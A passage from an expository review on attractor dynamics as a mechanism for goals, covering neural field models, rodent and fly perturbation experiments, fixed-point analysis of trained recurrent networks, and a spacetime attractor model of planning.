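where τ sets the speed, h is a negative resting level, the sᵢ are inputs and σ is a threshold function that runs from 0 to 1. The function ω describes the connections. It is positive between nearby points, which therefore support each other, and negative between distant ones, which therefore compete. The position of the peak gives the content of the intention, such as where to drive.

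A single point with a sharp threshold at zero can model how an intention starts and stops. Its activity u obeys τ du/dt = −u + h + s + wσ(u), where h is the resting level, s is the input, w is the strength of self-excitation, and σ(u) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If h = −2 and w = 3, then with no input u has two stable values, −2 (off) and +1 (on). An input above 2 eliminates the off state, so the point switches on, and it stays on after the input ends. Inhibition stronger than 1 eliminates the on state and switches the point off. If w is only 1.5, the point cannot stay on without input, but any input between 0.5 and 2 keeps it in its current state. Fluctuations within that range therefore don't switch it, but it has no lasting memory once the input ends.

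Tekülve and Schöner use inhibition to end an intention once the agent has achieved it. Each intention sends a prediction of its desired result to a second group of neurons, which represents the "condition of satisfaction". When perception matches the prediction, this group becomes active and switches the intention off. In the example, inhibition of 1.5 would be enough to switch the unit off, and it would stay off afterwards. The intention can thus resist ordinary disturbances and still end when it is achieved.

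They built a simulated robot vehicle on these principles. It learned how paint colours combine and used this knowledge to paint blocks in colours it desired. An intention to drive kept the target location active until the vehicle's estimated position matched it. If the vehicle tried to recall a suitable object and found none in memory, a "condition of dissatisfaction" ended the attempt and the vehicle went exploring.

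The robot shows that stable peaks are enough for a task with several steps. The argument that they are necessary is weaker. Agents need to resist disturbances, but the memoryless controller described earlier does this without stable peaks, because it keeps correcting its course towards a target fixed in its formula. Tekülve and Schöner's case, like the mathematical argument from noise, is strongest for an agent whose goal cue is no longer present.

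### Dopamine and the reach of a goal

A mouse may set off for a favourite place without any particular prompt. Naudé, Sarazin and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors*, note that standard attractor models need either a cue or random noise to send the network towards a goal. In their model, MAGNet, a burst of dopamine can do this. A simulated mouse runs around an arena, and its position excites the matching neurons in a recurrent network. The mouse then heads for the place whose neurons are most active. Before learning, that is its current position, so it wanders, mostly along the walls.

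Dopamine has both a lasting and a brief effect on this network. When the mouse finds a reward, dopamine permanently strengthens the connections among neurons that represent the place. This creates an attractor that draws the mouse in only from nearby. Later bursts of dopamine briefly increase NMDA receptor currents across the network. The increase has the most effect where connections are already strong, so the attractor's basin becomes deeper and wider, and the mouse can set off towards the rewarded place from across the arena.

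For an arena with one rewarded place, Naudé and colleagues reduce the model to an energy that depends on the mouse's distance p from that place and the level of dopamine D. With their constants combined into a and b, it is

E(p, D) = a w(p) I(D) + ½ b D p².

Here w(p) is the strength of the learned connections and I(D) is the excitatory current, which counts as negative because it flows into the neurons. The first term makes a steep well around the rewarded place. The second makes a wide, shallow bowl that slopes toward that place from everywhere in the arena, with slope bDp. Both terms are negligible unless the mouse has learned the place and dopamine is present.

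The team tested this on real mice. They first taught mice to prefer the centre of a round arena by electrically stimulating a reward pathway whenever the mice went there. Then they used light to activate dopamine neurons when the mice were away from the centre. The 11 mice in this condition sped up, turned towards the centre and moved closer to it. In a square arena where mice had never received a reward, the same light stimulation had no significant effect on speed, direction or distance. As the model had predicted, the stimulation also didn't change the chance that a mouse already near the centre would head for it.

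These results count against the idea that dopamine just makes animals move more. They are less decisive about attractors, because the team measured movement and did not record the network that supposedly held the goal. If dopamine strengthened the influence of a stored map of rewarding places on movement, similar behaviour could result whether or not the map had stable states. Naudé and colleagues write that their results depend on attractor dynamics but not on the network being in the prefrontal cortex. This claim is about their model, so it does not show that every goal-seeking agent needs attractor dynamics.

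### Why experimenters disturb the circuit

Khona and Fiete explain why recording is rarely enough to identify an attractor. Activity may keep to a few patterns only because the animal is doing a few things or receiving a few kinds of input. The activity may also come from another region whose connections allow only those patterns through. Even when a circuit clearly holds information, many designs may fit the recordings. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, found a large family of models for the circuit that keeps the eyes still, with different balances of excitation and inhibition.

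Recordings are more informative when the brain receives little input from the outside world. Cells that signal the direction of a rodent's head keep to the same ring of states during REM sleep as during waking, even though the head isn't moving. Grid cells, which help represent location, also keep their relationships to one another during sleep, whereas place cells do not. Khona and Fiete take this as evidence that the brain itself generates the head-direction and grid patterns.

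Disturbing a circuit's activity is a more direct way to tell these possibilities apart. The effect of the disturbance fades in a leaky circuit and always remains in a circuit that doesn't correct errors. A circuit with a line attractor or two separate attractors cancels some disturbances and keeps the effect of others, depending on their direction or size. Recovery alone is weak evidence that the disturbed region contains an attractor, because input from another region might be restoring the activity. If the effect persists after the disturbance ends, the disturbed region probably either contains the attractor or feeds into it.

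### Two states in the mouse and a ring in the fly

Inagaki and colleagues (2019) tested for two attractors in the mouse's anterior lateral motor cortex, an area that prepares movements. A cue told the mouse which way to lick, but it had to wait about a second before responding. During the wait, activity moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. When the team briefly disturbed the area with light, activity either returned to the end point it had been approaching or went to the opposite one, in which case the mouse licked the wrong way. This combination of outcomes is hard to explain with a memory that simply fades or an input that holds the activity in place.

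The loop extends beyond that area to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. In experiments described in *Light Up the Brain*, silencing the thalamus during the wait almost abolished activity in the motor area, and silencing the motor area greatly reduced activity in the thalamus. Silencing either one impaired movements to the opposite side of the body but not to the same side.

Khona and Fiete suggest that the mouse's circuit has two stable states because the animal was trained for a long time to choose between two responses. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice instead had to learn how long to wait before licking, and their frontal cortex and striatum together produced activity that ramped up steadily, like an adjustable timer. The same cortical area therefore seems able to support different dynamics for different tasks.

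The clearest test of a continuous attractor comes from the fruit fly. A bump of activity in a ring-shaped part of its brain moves around as the fly turns, like a compass needle. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, watched this bump in flies that were flying with their heads fixed, and used light to create an artificial one elsewhere on the ring. The original bump died away, and the circuit maintained the artificial one. This is how a ring attractor should behave, because bumps compete until only one survives, and that one is stable at any position. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman, the senior researcher, calls it the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor the team has.

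The two experiments establish that brains contain stable states of the kind that the models of goals require, and that in the mouse these states control what the animal does next. Neither experiment tested a goal in the full sense defined earlier. The mouse's circuit stored a planned movement and the fly's stored a heading, and nobody made the reward less desirable to see whether the stored state changed.

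### A lasting state in the hypothalamus

In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to motivation. Neurons in one part of a male mouse's hypothalamus are active when it fights, and their activity appears to track how aggressive it is. They respond similarly when the mouse watches others fight, so the team could study mice that only watched, with their heads fixed under a microscope.

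A statistical model fitted to the recordings found one slow dimension, a line along which activity built up and lingered, and one fast dimension at right angles to it. The team then took away the fighting mice, which removed input that might have been maintaining the activity. They used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, for two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. In eight mice, each pulse to neurons that contributed to the slow dimension moved the activity further along the line, until it levelled off after the third pulse. In seven mice, pulses to neurons that contributed to the fast dimension pushed the activity off the line, and it came back to about where it had been. When the team first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position rather than the original one.

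The memory leaks, with a time constant of roughly 50 to 200 seconds along the slow dimension, so between 67% and 90% of a pulse's effect would survive a 20-second gap. The leak was slower in mice whose slow-dimension neurons excited each other more strongly, and across eight mice the strength of this coupling accounted for 87% of the variance in the time constant. Feedback may not fully explain the memory, however. In the team's simulations, networks with the measured density of connections could hold activity for long enough with slow chemical signals, which lasted about 20 seconds, but not with ordinary fast synapses. Slow signals also reduced the simulated attractor's need for precise tuning, which was the main weakness of continuous attractors in the mathematical work.

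This is strong evidence that neurons in the hypothalamus can generate an approximate line attractor. The evidence that the attractor controls behaviour is weaker, because stimulating the neurons caused no obvious change in what the restrained mice did. An aggressive state also differs from a goal. It may make a mouse more ready to attack for minutes at a time, but it does not specify a particular outcome.

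### The moment of commitment

Many models of decisions assume that attractors shape the whole process, from the first piece of evidence to the final choice. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, found something different in rats. A rat kept its head still while clicks came from its left and right, then turned to the side with more clicks to get water. The team recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and striatum of 12 rats. They then trained a neural network to infer the rule that governed the activity,

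dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise,

where z is the state of the decision and u is the clicks. The gaps between clicks made it possible to separate what the circuit does by itself, F(z, 0), from the extra change that a click causes, F(z, u) − F(z, 0).

At first the clicks moved the state and the circuit's own dynamics were slow. Later those dynamics took over, the clicks had little effect, and the state turned in a new direction. Earlier attractor models don't predict this sequence because they place a stable line or valley under the state from the start. A model restricted to those designs fitted the data less well across 27 sessions.

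Luo and colleagues proposed that the takeover is the moment when the rat makes up its mind. If so, later clicks should not affect its choice. They could identify the moment in about a third of trials, and its timing varied widely, sometimes coming more than a second before the rat moved. They then compared the clicks with the rats' choices in 9,397 trials where the clicks continued long enough before and after that moment. The clicks influenced the choice up to that moment, and then their influence dropped abruptly to zero.

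The check on behaviour matters because the team inferred the dynamics from recordings and did not disturb the circuit at the estimated moment. A state that does not respond to new evidence behaves like one that has entered an attractor's basin, but it may not have reached a fixed point, and it has to last only until the rat turns. The finding suggests that a brain can gather evidence without strong attractors and rely on its own dynamics only once it has chosen.

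### Memory without steady firing

Some memories may not need persistent firing. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed in 2008 that a recently active synapse transmits more strongly for a second or so, and that this change can hold a memory while the neurons are quiet. Any general burst of input would then revive the right pattern, because the strengthened synapses respond most. Rose and colleagues (2016) found signs of such "activity-silent" memory in people who were remembering two items. The trace of the item they were not using disappeared from recordings of brain activity, and a magnetic pulse to the cortex briefly brought it back. But recordings from outside the skull can miss weak firing, so the neurons may not have been completely silent.

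Khona and Fiete reply that these models still depend on feedback. The synapses can revive a pattern only if earlier learning has linked its neurons into a group that excites itself, so the models can't explain memory for something entirely new. Longer delays also require bursts of activity to refresh the synapses. If the change in a synapse fades with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, about half is left after one second and less than 4% after five. With regular refreshing, the neurons and synapses together would go through a repeating cycle, which could be an attractor. So part of the disagreement is about whether the network's state includes its synapses or only its firing. For delays of a second or two, though, a fading trace in the synapses may be enough, with no stable state under either definition.

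Another challenge comes from recordings in which the pattern that represents a memory changes during the delay, so that a decoder trained on early activity fails on later activity. Mathematical analysis has shown that a chain of neurons without feedback would produce this. But an attractor network also changes while it settles, and a cue may first push it into a state very different from its final one, so it matters whether the change stops. Averaging across trials can also mislead, because sudden turns that happen at different times in different trials blur into one smooth curve, as Luo and colleagues showed.

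Animals can also pass the devaluation test, a standard test of goal-directed action, without part of the prefrontal cortex. Ostlund and Balleine (2005) damaged the prelimbic area of rats' prefrontal cortex before or after training them to work for food. Rats damaged after training passed the test, while those damaged before it failed. The rats evidently didn't need that area to use what they had already learned about the outcomes of their actions. However, the test doesn't require an animal to hold a recent cue in mind, and lasting changes in synapses elsewhere could store the link between action and outcome.

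A defender of attractors can answer that the stable state lies in another region or extends across several, as the loop between the motor cortex and the thalamus does. Khona and Fiete accept that a brain may use attractor dynamics even when nobody knows which circuit produces them. But this makes the theory harder to refute, because experimenters have to know where to look for an attractor before they can disturb it.

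## Small recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network, restart it from any state and disturb it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Neuroscientists therefore train small recurrent networks on tasks they would otherwise give to monkeys or rats, then work out how the networks solve them. They choose the task and the general form of the network but not the mechanism, so any attractors they find arise from training.

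### Searching for states that barely change

Sussillo and Barak developed a widely used method for this. Suppose the activity x of a trained network changes at the rate dx/dt = F(x). They define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed at which the network leaves state x. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A computer takes hundreds of states that the network passes through during the task and adjusts each one, step by step, so that q falls. If q reaches zero, the search has found a fixed point. If q gets stuck at a small positive value, it has found a place where the network slows down without stopping. Simply running the network until it settles would find only the stable points, whereas this search also finds saddles.

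The next step is to linearise F near each of these points, using its matrix of derivatives J. In continuous time, a direction with a negative eigenvalue is stable, and displacements along it fade with a time constant of 2 if the eigenvalue is −0.5 and 100 if it is −0.01. The network can store a graded value along a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero, while displacements grow along a direction with a positive eigenvalue. With a pair of complex eigenvalues, the state rotates at a speed given by their imaginary part.

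Sussillo and Barak ran 600 searches for fixed points in the network that stored the signs of three pulses, and found 26. Eight were the attractors that held the memories. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The eight memories are like the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one sign. A cube has only 12 edges, so some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. A designer would have had no reason to include the extra saddles. To test whether the network used the saddles, they gradually increased the size of a pulse. The state came closer to a saddle and, once the pulse was large enough, crossed into the basin of another memory.

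In the network that produced sine waves, each fixed point had two unstable directions. The imaginary part of their eigenvalues closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce, even though the network's activity stayed far from the fixed point.

The Hartman-Grobman theorem provides the mathematical support for linearising. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that, by this theorem, a network behaves like its linear approximation close to a fixed point, provided that no direction there is neutral. A perfect continuous attractor has a neutral direction, so the theorem does not cover it, although this has caused few problems in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a single linear approximation cannot describe a region containing several separate fixed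 points, so it cannot show how a network moves from one to another.

### Selecting the relevant evidence

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed monkeys a cloud of moving coloured dots. The monkeys had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue, and ignore the other. The irrelevant evidence still reached the prefrontal cortex, so the team trained a recurrent network on the same task to see how such a circuit could ignore it.

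In each context, the trained network had an approximate line attractor, and its position along the line recorded the evidence so far. Both kinds of evidence pushed the state off the line. The state then relaxed back, and the context determined whether it came back to a new position or to the old one. Three variables are enough to show how this works. Let x be the position along the line, and let m and c be the network's responses to motion and colour:

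dx/dt = kₘm + k_c c, dm/dt = −m + motion input, dc/dt = −c + colour input.

With no input, m and c decay to zero and x stays where it is. If a brief pulse of motion raises m to 1, m then decays with a time constant of 1 and adds a total of kₘ to x. If the cue for motion sets kₘ to 1 and k_c to 0, the network adds up the motion input, while the colour input decays without affecting x. The cue for colour does the reverse. The cue can do this without changing the connections because it is a constant input that changes how steeply the units respond, which changes J.

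Networks can also do the task in other ways. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues prove, under assumptions supported by monkey and rat data, that there are three solutions. The context can change how the network carries a push onto the line, as in the example, or it can change the part of the input that acts directly along the line, or the part that acts in other directions. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to the monkeys' recordings and found that two mechanisms fit equally well. In one, the context changed the recurrent dynamics, and in the other, it changed the inputs slightly. Both were linear within each context. A linear system can't have two isolated attractors, so these recordings can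 be explained without a separate stable state for each choice.

### Learning from rewards or from correct answers

Mante's network learned by supervised learning, in which the network is given the correct output. An agent that learns by reinforcement finds out only how much reward its actions bring. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a version of the same task with a delay between the evidence and the decision. Each network had 250 units and was trained until it reached 95% accuracy.

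To classify how each network represented the evidence, the team kept the stimulus on until the activity settled, then examined the largest eigenvalue. As in the earlier discrete-time examples, a size below 1 indicates stability. Networks trained by supervised learning almost always settled at a fixed point. Those trained by reinforcement often went into a lasting oscillation that never exactly repeated, particularly when the evidence was weak or ambiguous. Starting training from a wider range of random connection strengths made oscillations much more common under reinforcement but had almost no effect under supervised learning.

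The networks trained by reinforcement also developed two stable fixed points, one for each decision. During the stimulus, the network's state moved over a continuous surface according to the evidence. It stayed on that surface through the delay, then fell into the basin of one of the two fixed points. Early in training there was only one attracting region, and accuracy stayed at chance (50%). Accuracy began to rise when the second decision state appeared, along with two groups of units, each exciting itself and inhibiting the other, as in Wang's model of decision-making in monkeys. The attractors continued to change long after accuracy had levelled off.

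The timing suggests that the two decision states matter, although slowly fading states could also carry the evidence across a short delay. Showing that the attractors were necessary would require removing them while leaving the rest of the network intact, which Kononov and colleagues did not do.

The team suspects that the oscillations also have a function, because they appear where evidence is hardest to integrate and accompany gains in performance. But the supervised networks reached the same accuracy with almost no oscillations, so the task doesn't require them. The team also found the oscillations by keeping the stimulus on for longer than in an ordinary trial, so they show how a network responds to continuing evidence, not how it remembers evidence that has ended.

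### Memories that drift, rotate or move on

Some networks solve memory tasks without settling into a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, each of which could take any value in a range. The network had to store two numbers, and training produced a surface of slow points with only two true fixed points on it, rather than the perfect flat surface of fixed points a designer might have built. When the researchers left the network alone for 1,000 seconds, its state drifted visibly along the surface, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter. Random changes to the connections sped up the drift, as expected from the fragility of continuous attractors, but the network still gave good answers after small changes.

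A state can also linger where a fixed point has only just failed to form. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) calls such a place a ghost and reduces it to one dimension. A simple equation of this kind is

dx/dt = a + x²,

where a is a small positive number. There is no fixed point, since the right-hand side is never zero, but the state slows to a crawl near x = 0 and takes about π/√a units of time to get past. This is 31 units if a is 0.01 and 314 if a is 0.0001. In a larger network the other directions are stable, so they funnel nearby states into the slow channel. To an experimenter who observes for 20 units of time, a ghost that lasts 300 looks the same as an attractor.

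Sussillo and Barak themselves note that few realistic tasks need unlimited memory, so a slow point may be all that a network requires. Accepting slow points also makes counting attractors partly a matter of judgement. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* objects that researchers choose the threshold for slowness subjectively, and that linear approximations are not valid around slow points. Sussillo and Barak had argued that they can be valid if the drift is small compared with the linear term. They tested this by replacing their averaging network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each slow point. The patchwork stored a new pulse accurately, with a typical error of about 0.08 on a scale from roughly −1 to 1, but it was less accurate when it had to shift the previous pulse into the place of the older one, where the error was about 0.27.

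Other networks store information in activity that keeps changing. The limit cycles that Kurtkaya and colleagues found hold information in a repeating loop of states. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained a network to remember, over a delay of several seconds, which of two rules applied. Its units became active one after another and its overall pattern of activity rotated, as in recordings from rodents and monkeys. The rule's role is similar to a goal's, because it determines how the network must treat later evidence.

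### Goals and short-lived changes in synapses

Masse and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with synapses that change strength briefly after use, as in the models of activity-silent memory. They then swapped either the activity or the synaptic strengths between trials to see which swap damaged performance. Nakamura and Katori (2026) explain in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics* that this method distinguishes information the network uses from information a decoder can read. Synaptic changes were enough for simple storage, with little persistent activity, but the networks relied more on persistent activity when they had to transform what they remembered before responding. Synaptic storage therefore seems better suited to an agent that only has to remember a goal than to one that must also transform it during the delay.

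Nakamura and Katori tested whether synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken depending on the sending unit's activity help an agent to act on a goal over several steps. Their agent starts in the centre of a five-by-five grid. A cue shows one of eight goals for a second, and the agent makes its first three moves two, four and six seconds after the cue ends. Every goal is three moves away, and the agent can make a fourth move if one goes wrong. The agent's memory is a reservoir, a network of 100 randomly connected units. Training adjusts only the output connections, which estimate the value of each move. One version of the network has the changing synapses.

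With noise in the units and the same overall connection strength, agents with changing synapses reached the goal in 81.9% of trials and those with fixed synapses in 43.7%. Part of this gap arose because the chosen strength suited the changing synapses better. With the best strength for each version, the figures were 86.3% and 71.6%. Keeping information about a goal is evidently easier than keeping it in a form that controls action. In the comparison at equal strength, a decoder could read the goal from the activity of the agents with fixed synapses 99.2% of the time during the delay. At the third move, the decoder identified the goal correctly while the agent made a wrong move in 38.3% of decisions with fixed synapses and 14.6% with changing ones.

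In a further version, Nakamura and Katori calculated each synapse's strength afresh from the current activity, so the synapses stored no history, yet agents still succeeded in 83.9% of trials. Changing synapses helped because activity altered the strength of the network's feedback loop. When the researchers almost eliminated the recurrent connections and removed the feedback from the outputs, agents whose units had time constants of half a second to one second succeeded in at most 7.1% of trials. A unit with a time constant of one second retains only about 0.25% of a signal after six seconds, so slow units were not enough without the loop. But if the units had time constants of 1.25 seconds or more and the connection strength suited them, fixed synapses did about as well as changing ones.

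The title's claim that plasticity "stabilizes" the dynamics means that the goal remains usable for later moves. Nakamura and Katori state that they did not directly demonstrate fixed points or show that the network's states converge again after a disturbance. Their results support recurrence as a way for this kind of agent to keep a goal, but do not establish whether the goal was held in an attractor.

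### Why people and networks stick with a goal

In all these tasks, the experimenter sets the goal. Aenugu (2027), in *Building agency*, studied people who choose among several goals and may change their minds. In a card game, players collect suits of seven cat, hat or car tokens and earn points only for complete suits. One suit is easier to collect than the others during each block of 30 rounds, and the easier suit changes in the next block. Players keep their tokens when they switch suits, so they lose nothing by leaving one unfinished for a while.

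Suppose a player needs two more hats, which now arrive in 20% of attempts, and five more cats, which arrive in 80%. The hats will take ten rounds on average and the cats just over six, so the cats are the better choice. But people tended to stay with the suit on which they had made the most progress. When that suit differed from the one a simulated player that looked ahead would choose, people more often chose the suit with the most progress. In *Building momentum* (2025), Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this by a quantity they call momentum, which builds up as a person makes progress and carries over from round to round. Momentum accounted for people's choices better than the alternatives they tested.

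In *Goals as dynamical attractors*, Aenugu studies goal commitment in recurrent networks, some trained by reinforcement learning and others trained to copy the choices of human players. Aenugu developed measures of how attractor-like a network's activity is, checked them on artificial systems with known dynamics, and found attractor-like patterns in the trained networks that corresponded to commitment to a goal. Aenugu proposes that these patterns come from a circuit in which each goal excites itself and inhibits its rivals, while momentum slowly changes how strongly each goal holds. In such a circuit, switching goals is hard because the network's own dynamics oppose the change.

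In the two-state unit described earlier, a single input of about 1.9 is enough to flip the state. If momentum adds a constant drive of 0.3 towards the current state, the input needed rises to about 2.6. If the drive exceeds about 0.53, the other state disappears, and no brief input can produce a lasting switch until momentum falls.

Of the work on trained networks, this comes closest to goal pursuit as people ordinarily understand it, and the circuit shows how one mechanism could produce both persistence and switching costs. The argument from copied choices is weaker, because a network that learns to imitate people who persist has to persist too, whatever their reasons. Players in the card game can also see their progress on every round, so a rule with no memory, such as "collect whichever suit is fullest", would also stay with one goal for long stretches. To test whether persistence depends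 on the network's internal state or on visible progress, an experimenter could hide the tokens, or reset the network's state between rounds, and check whether the network still keeps to its goal.

### How much depends on the task

Trained networks often reuse attractors when they learn several tasks. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide describes networks whose learned strategies mirrored the tasks' shared subtasks, using building blocks that included attractors and decision boundaries. Such findings suggest that stable states are a common solution, but the choice of tasks favours them. Most laboratory tasks remove the evidence and then require one of a few answers after a delay, so they reward a network for keeping its choice stable.

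Networks trained on similar tasks can develop different dynamics. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025) describes networks trained to detect when the better of two options had changed. Their activity was steady at some times and changed at others. Another team's networks, trained to detect a similar change, had a line attractor. The difference may be partly due to method, because the reversal study did not fully analyse its networks as dynamical systems. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a network trained to plan under changing rewards has only one stable fixed point.

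None of these experiments could show that pursuing goals requires recurrence, because the researchers built recurrence into every network that learned its task. The reservoir with almost no recurrent connections failed, but it had no record of past inputs, so its failure shows only that an agent needs some memory once the cue has gone. The case for stable states would also be stronger if networks that cannot form several of them, such as contracting networks, failed on the same tasks after equally careful training.

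## Planning by settling: the spacetime attractor

An agent that remembers its goal must still work out which moves will reach it. Most planning programs search by simulating possible sequences of moves and comparing the results. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes a recurrent network that instead settles into a complete route, much as the fly's compass settles on one heading. Kris Jensen, who led the work, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that someone who knows the constraints of their day, such as an important appointment, doesn't have to think about every action, because the prefrontal cortex fills in the details.

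The spacetime attractor model builds on recordings from mice and monkeys carrying out sequences of actions, in which different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different steps of the sequence at the same time. Earlier recurrent models also planned routes. The one in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) did so by letting activity spread through a simulated prefrontal cortex. The spacetime attractor differs in having separate units for each future moment.

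### A unit for every place and time

Each unit stands for being at a particular place after a particular number of moves. Units for consecutive moments excite each other if the agent could get from one place to the other in one move. Units for the same moment compete, because the agent can't be in two places at once. The network receives as input the agent's current location and the reward available at each place at each future moment. If someone had a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for two hours after that, the restaurant's unit for hour two and the cinema's unit for hour four would receive reward input.

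Write r(i,d) for the activity of the unit for place i in d moves, and z(i,d) for its potential, which is the logarithm of that activity. Let A(i,j) be 1 if the agent can move from j to i and 0 otherwise, and let R(i,d) be the reward at place i in d moves. At each iteration the potential changes according to

τ Δz(i,d) = −z(i,d) + βR(i,d) + log Σⱼ A(i,j) r(j,d−1) + log Σₖ A(k,i) r(k,d+1).

The first sum is a forward message, the total activity of the places from which the agent could arrive at i. The second is a backward message, the total activity of the places it could go to next. The constant β sets the weight of rewards and is usually 9. With τ = 50, each iteration moves the potential a fiftieth of the way towards the sum of its inputs. The activities for each moment are then rescaled to add up to 1, which is how the units compete:

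r(i,d) = e^z(i,d) / Σⱼ e^z(j,d).

At a fixed point the potential no longer changes, so

r\*(i,d) ∝ e^βR(i,d) × [Σⱼ A(i,j) r\*(j,d−1)] × [Σₖ A(k,i) r\*(k,d+1)].

The logarithms in the update become a product of the two messages, so a unit is inactive if either message is zero. A place can therefore be active only if it is reachable from the previous step and connected to the next one.

Suppose an agent at S can go to L or R. L leads to G, R leads to D, and there is a reward of 1 at G in two moves. All the activities start equal. A full update multiplies the ratio of G's activity to D's by e⁹, about 8,100, so G has 0.9999 of the activity for move two. The backward message then gives L the same share for move one, and the agent goes to L.

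The problem is harder if R also offers a reward of 0.5 after one move, because an agent that took the larger immediate reward would go the wrong way. Let x be the logarithm of the ratio of L's activity to R's at move one, and y the logarithm of the ratio of G's to D's at move two. The update becomes

τ dx/dt = −x + y − 4.5, τ dy/dt = −y + x + 9.

x starts at zero and falls at first, so the plan initially favours R. But y rises and pulls x up, and after about 1.4 time constants, or 70 iterations, x is positive and the plan favours L. The team runs the model for 400 iterations before each move, which is plenty of time for the later reward to determine the plan.

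After the agent moves, what was two moves away is one move away, so the whole plan has to shift by one group of units. The updated location and reward inputs can cause this shift on their own, but the team made it more reliable by adding connections that copy activity to the group for the previous moment. These connections operate only briefly after each move.

### Planning as inference

The equations come from an approach called planning as inference, which treats the agent's future as something unknown to be worked out from evidence. Imagine that the agent wanders at random, and that each step counts as a success with a probability proportional to e^βR. Given that every step was a success, where was the agent at each moment? The probability of a path is then proportional to

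P(path) × e^(β × total reward),

where P(path) is the chance of taking that path at random. In the first version of the example, the two paths are equally likely at random, so the one through L comes out at 8,100 to 1, or 0.9999.

A standard method, the forward-backward algorithm, calculates the exact answer with one sweep in each direction. To do this, a brain would need three groups of neurons for each moment, one for the forward messages, one for the backward messages and one for their product. The spacetime attractor needs only one group for each moment because it treats the agent's position at that moment as independent of its position at the others. As a result, a unit's own activity comes back to it in its neighbours' messages, and the network counts the same evidence again. In the example, another round of updates raises the odds on G from 8,100:1 to about 66 million:1, although the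 exact answer hasn't changed.

This double counting makes the network commit to one route, which is useful to an agent that can take only one. Suppose two equally good routes lead to the goal, each through three places that the other doesn't use. Exact inference gives each route a probability of one half. In the network, if the activity at each of the three moments starts split 55 to 45, the logarithm of the ratio doubles every two full updates, and after eight updates the split is 96 to 4. The team ran the network 1,000 times with noise on a maze with separate routes, and it settled sometimes on one route and sometimes on the other, without a strong bias.

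The same tendency can trap the network in a poor plan. In a maze with a short and a long route, the network reliably settled on the short route from a neutral start, but it settled on the long one when the team started it close to that route.

The model also departs from exact inference by using the map A instead of the probabilities of random moves. A random walker is less likely to stay on a route with many side turnings. A route through two junctions with three exits each is nine times less likely than one through two places with a single exit each, and at β = 9 it would need about 0.24 more reward to make up for this. Using the map removes most of this bias against junctions. The team also numerically optimized the connections to match the exact answer as closely as possible. The optimized connections again resembled the map, with extra weak connections between more distant moments.

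### Goals that move

The team compared the model with two methods that neuroscientists often use to explain how animals choose. Temporal-difference learning estimates a value V for each place from experience. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it changes V(s) by a fraction of r + V(s′) − V(s). The successor representation stores how often an agent starting in one place can expect to visit each other place, giving less weight to later visits. Multiplying these expected visits by the current rewards gives the values, so a new goal doesn't require new learning.

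The tests measured how often the agent's first move was the best one. All three methods could find a goal that never moved. Temporal-difference learning failed when the goal changed from trial to trial, because its values reflected past rewards. The successor representation could handle that change but failed when the goal moved during a trial. If the goal will be at one place after one move and at another after three, the successor representation credits the agent for reaching either place at any time, so the agent may arrive after the goal has left. Only the spacetime attractor did well with moving goals. It also did well in the hardest task, called the reward landscape, where every place had a new random reward between −1 and +1 at every moment.

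The comparison shows that representing time explicitly helps, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of settling. The first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* acknowledges that the successor representation could also solve the reward landscape if it had a separate state for each combination of place and time, though this would take a lot of computation. One reviewer therefore saw the main contribution as the representation and its implementation with attractors, rather than a fundamentally new method of planning.

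### What trained networks learned

To see whether training would produce the same structure as the handmade model, the team trained recurrent networks of 800 units on the reward landscape, in mazes on a four-by-four grid. The networks learned to copy the moves of an optimal agent over trials of six moves. They received the full table of future rewards during a planning period before the first move, and no reward information after that. The team scored only the next move and penalised high activity and large weights, so training did not directly require a network to represent the rest of its route.

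Probes could read the agent's later positions from a network's activity before the agent had moved. The team tested each probe on a current location left out of its training data, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning the usual routes from that location. A probe trained at one point in the trial to read the position two moves ahead also worked at other points, which suggests that the plan moved through fixed groups of patterns, as in the handmade model.

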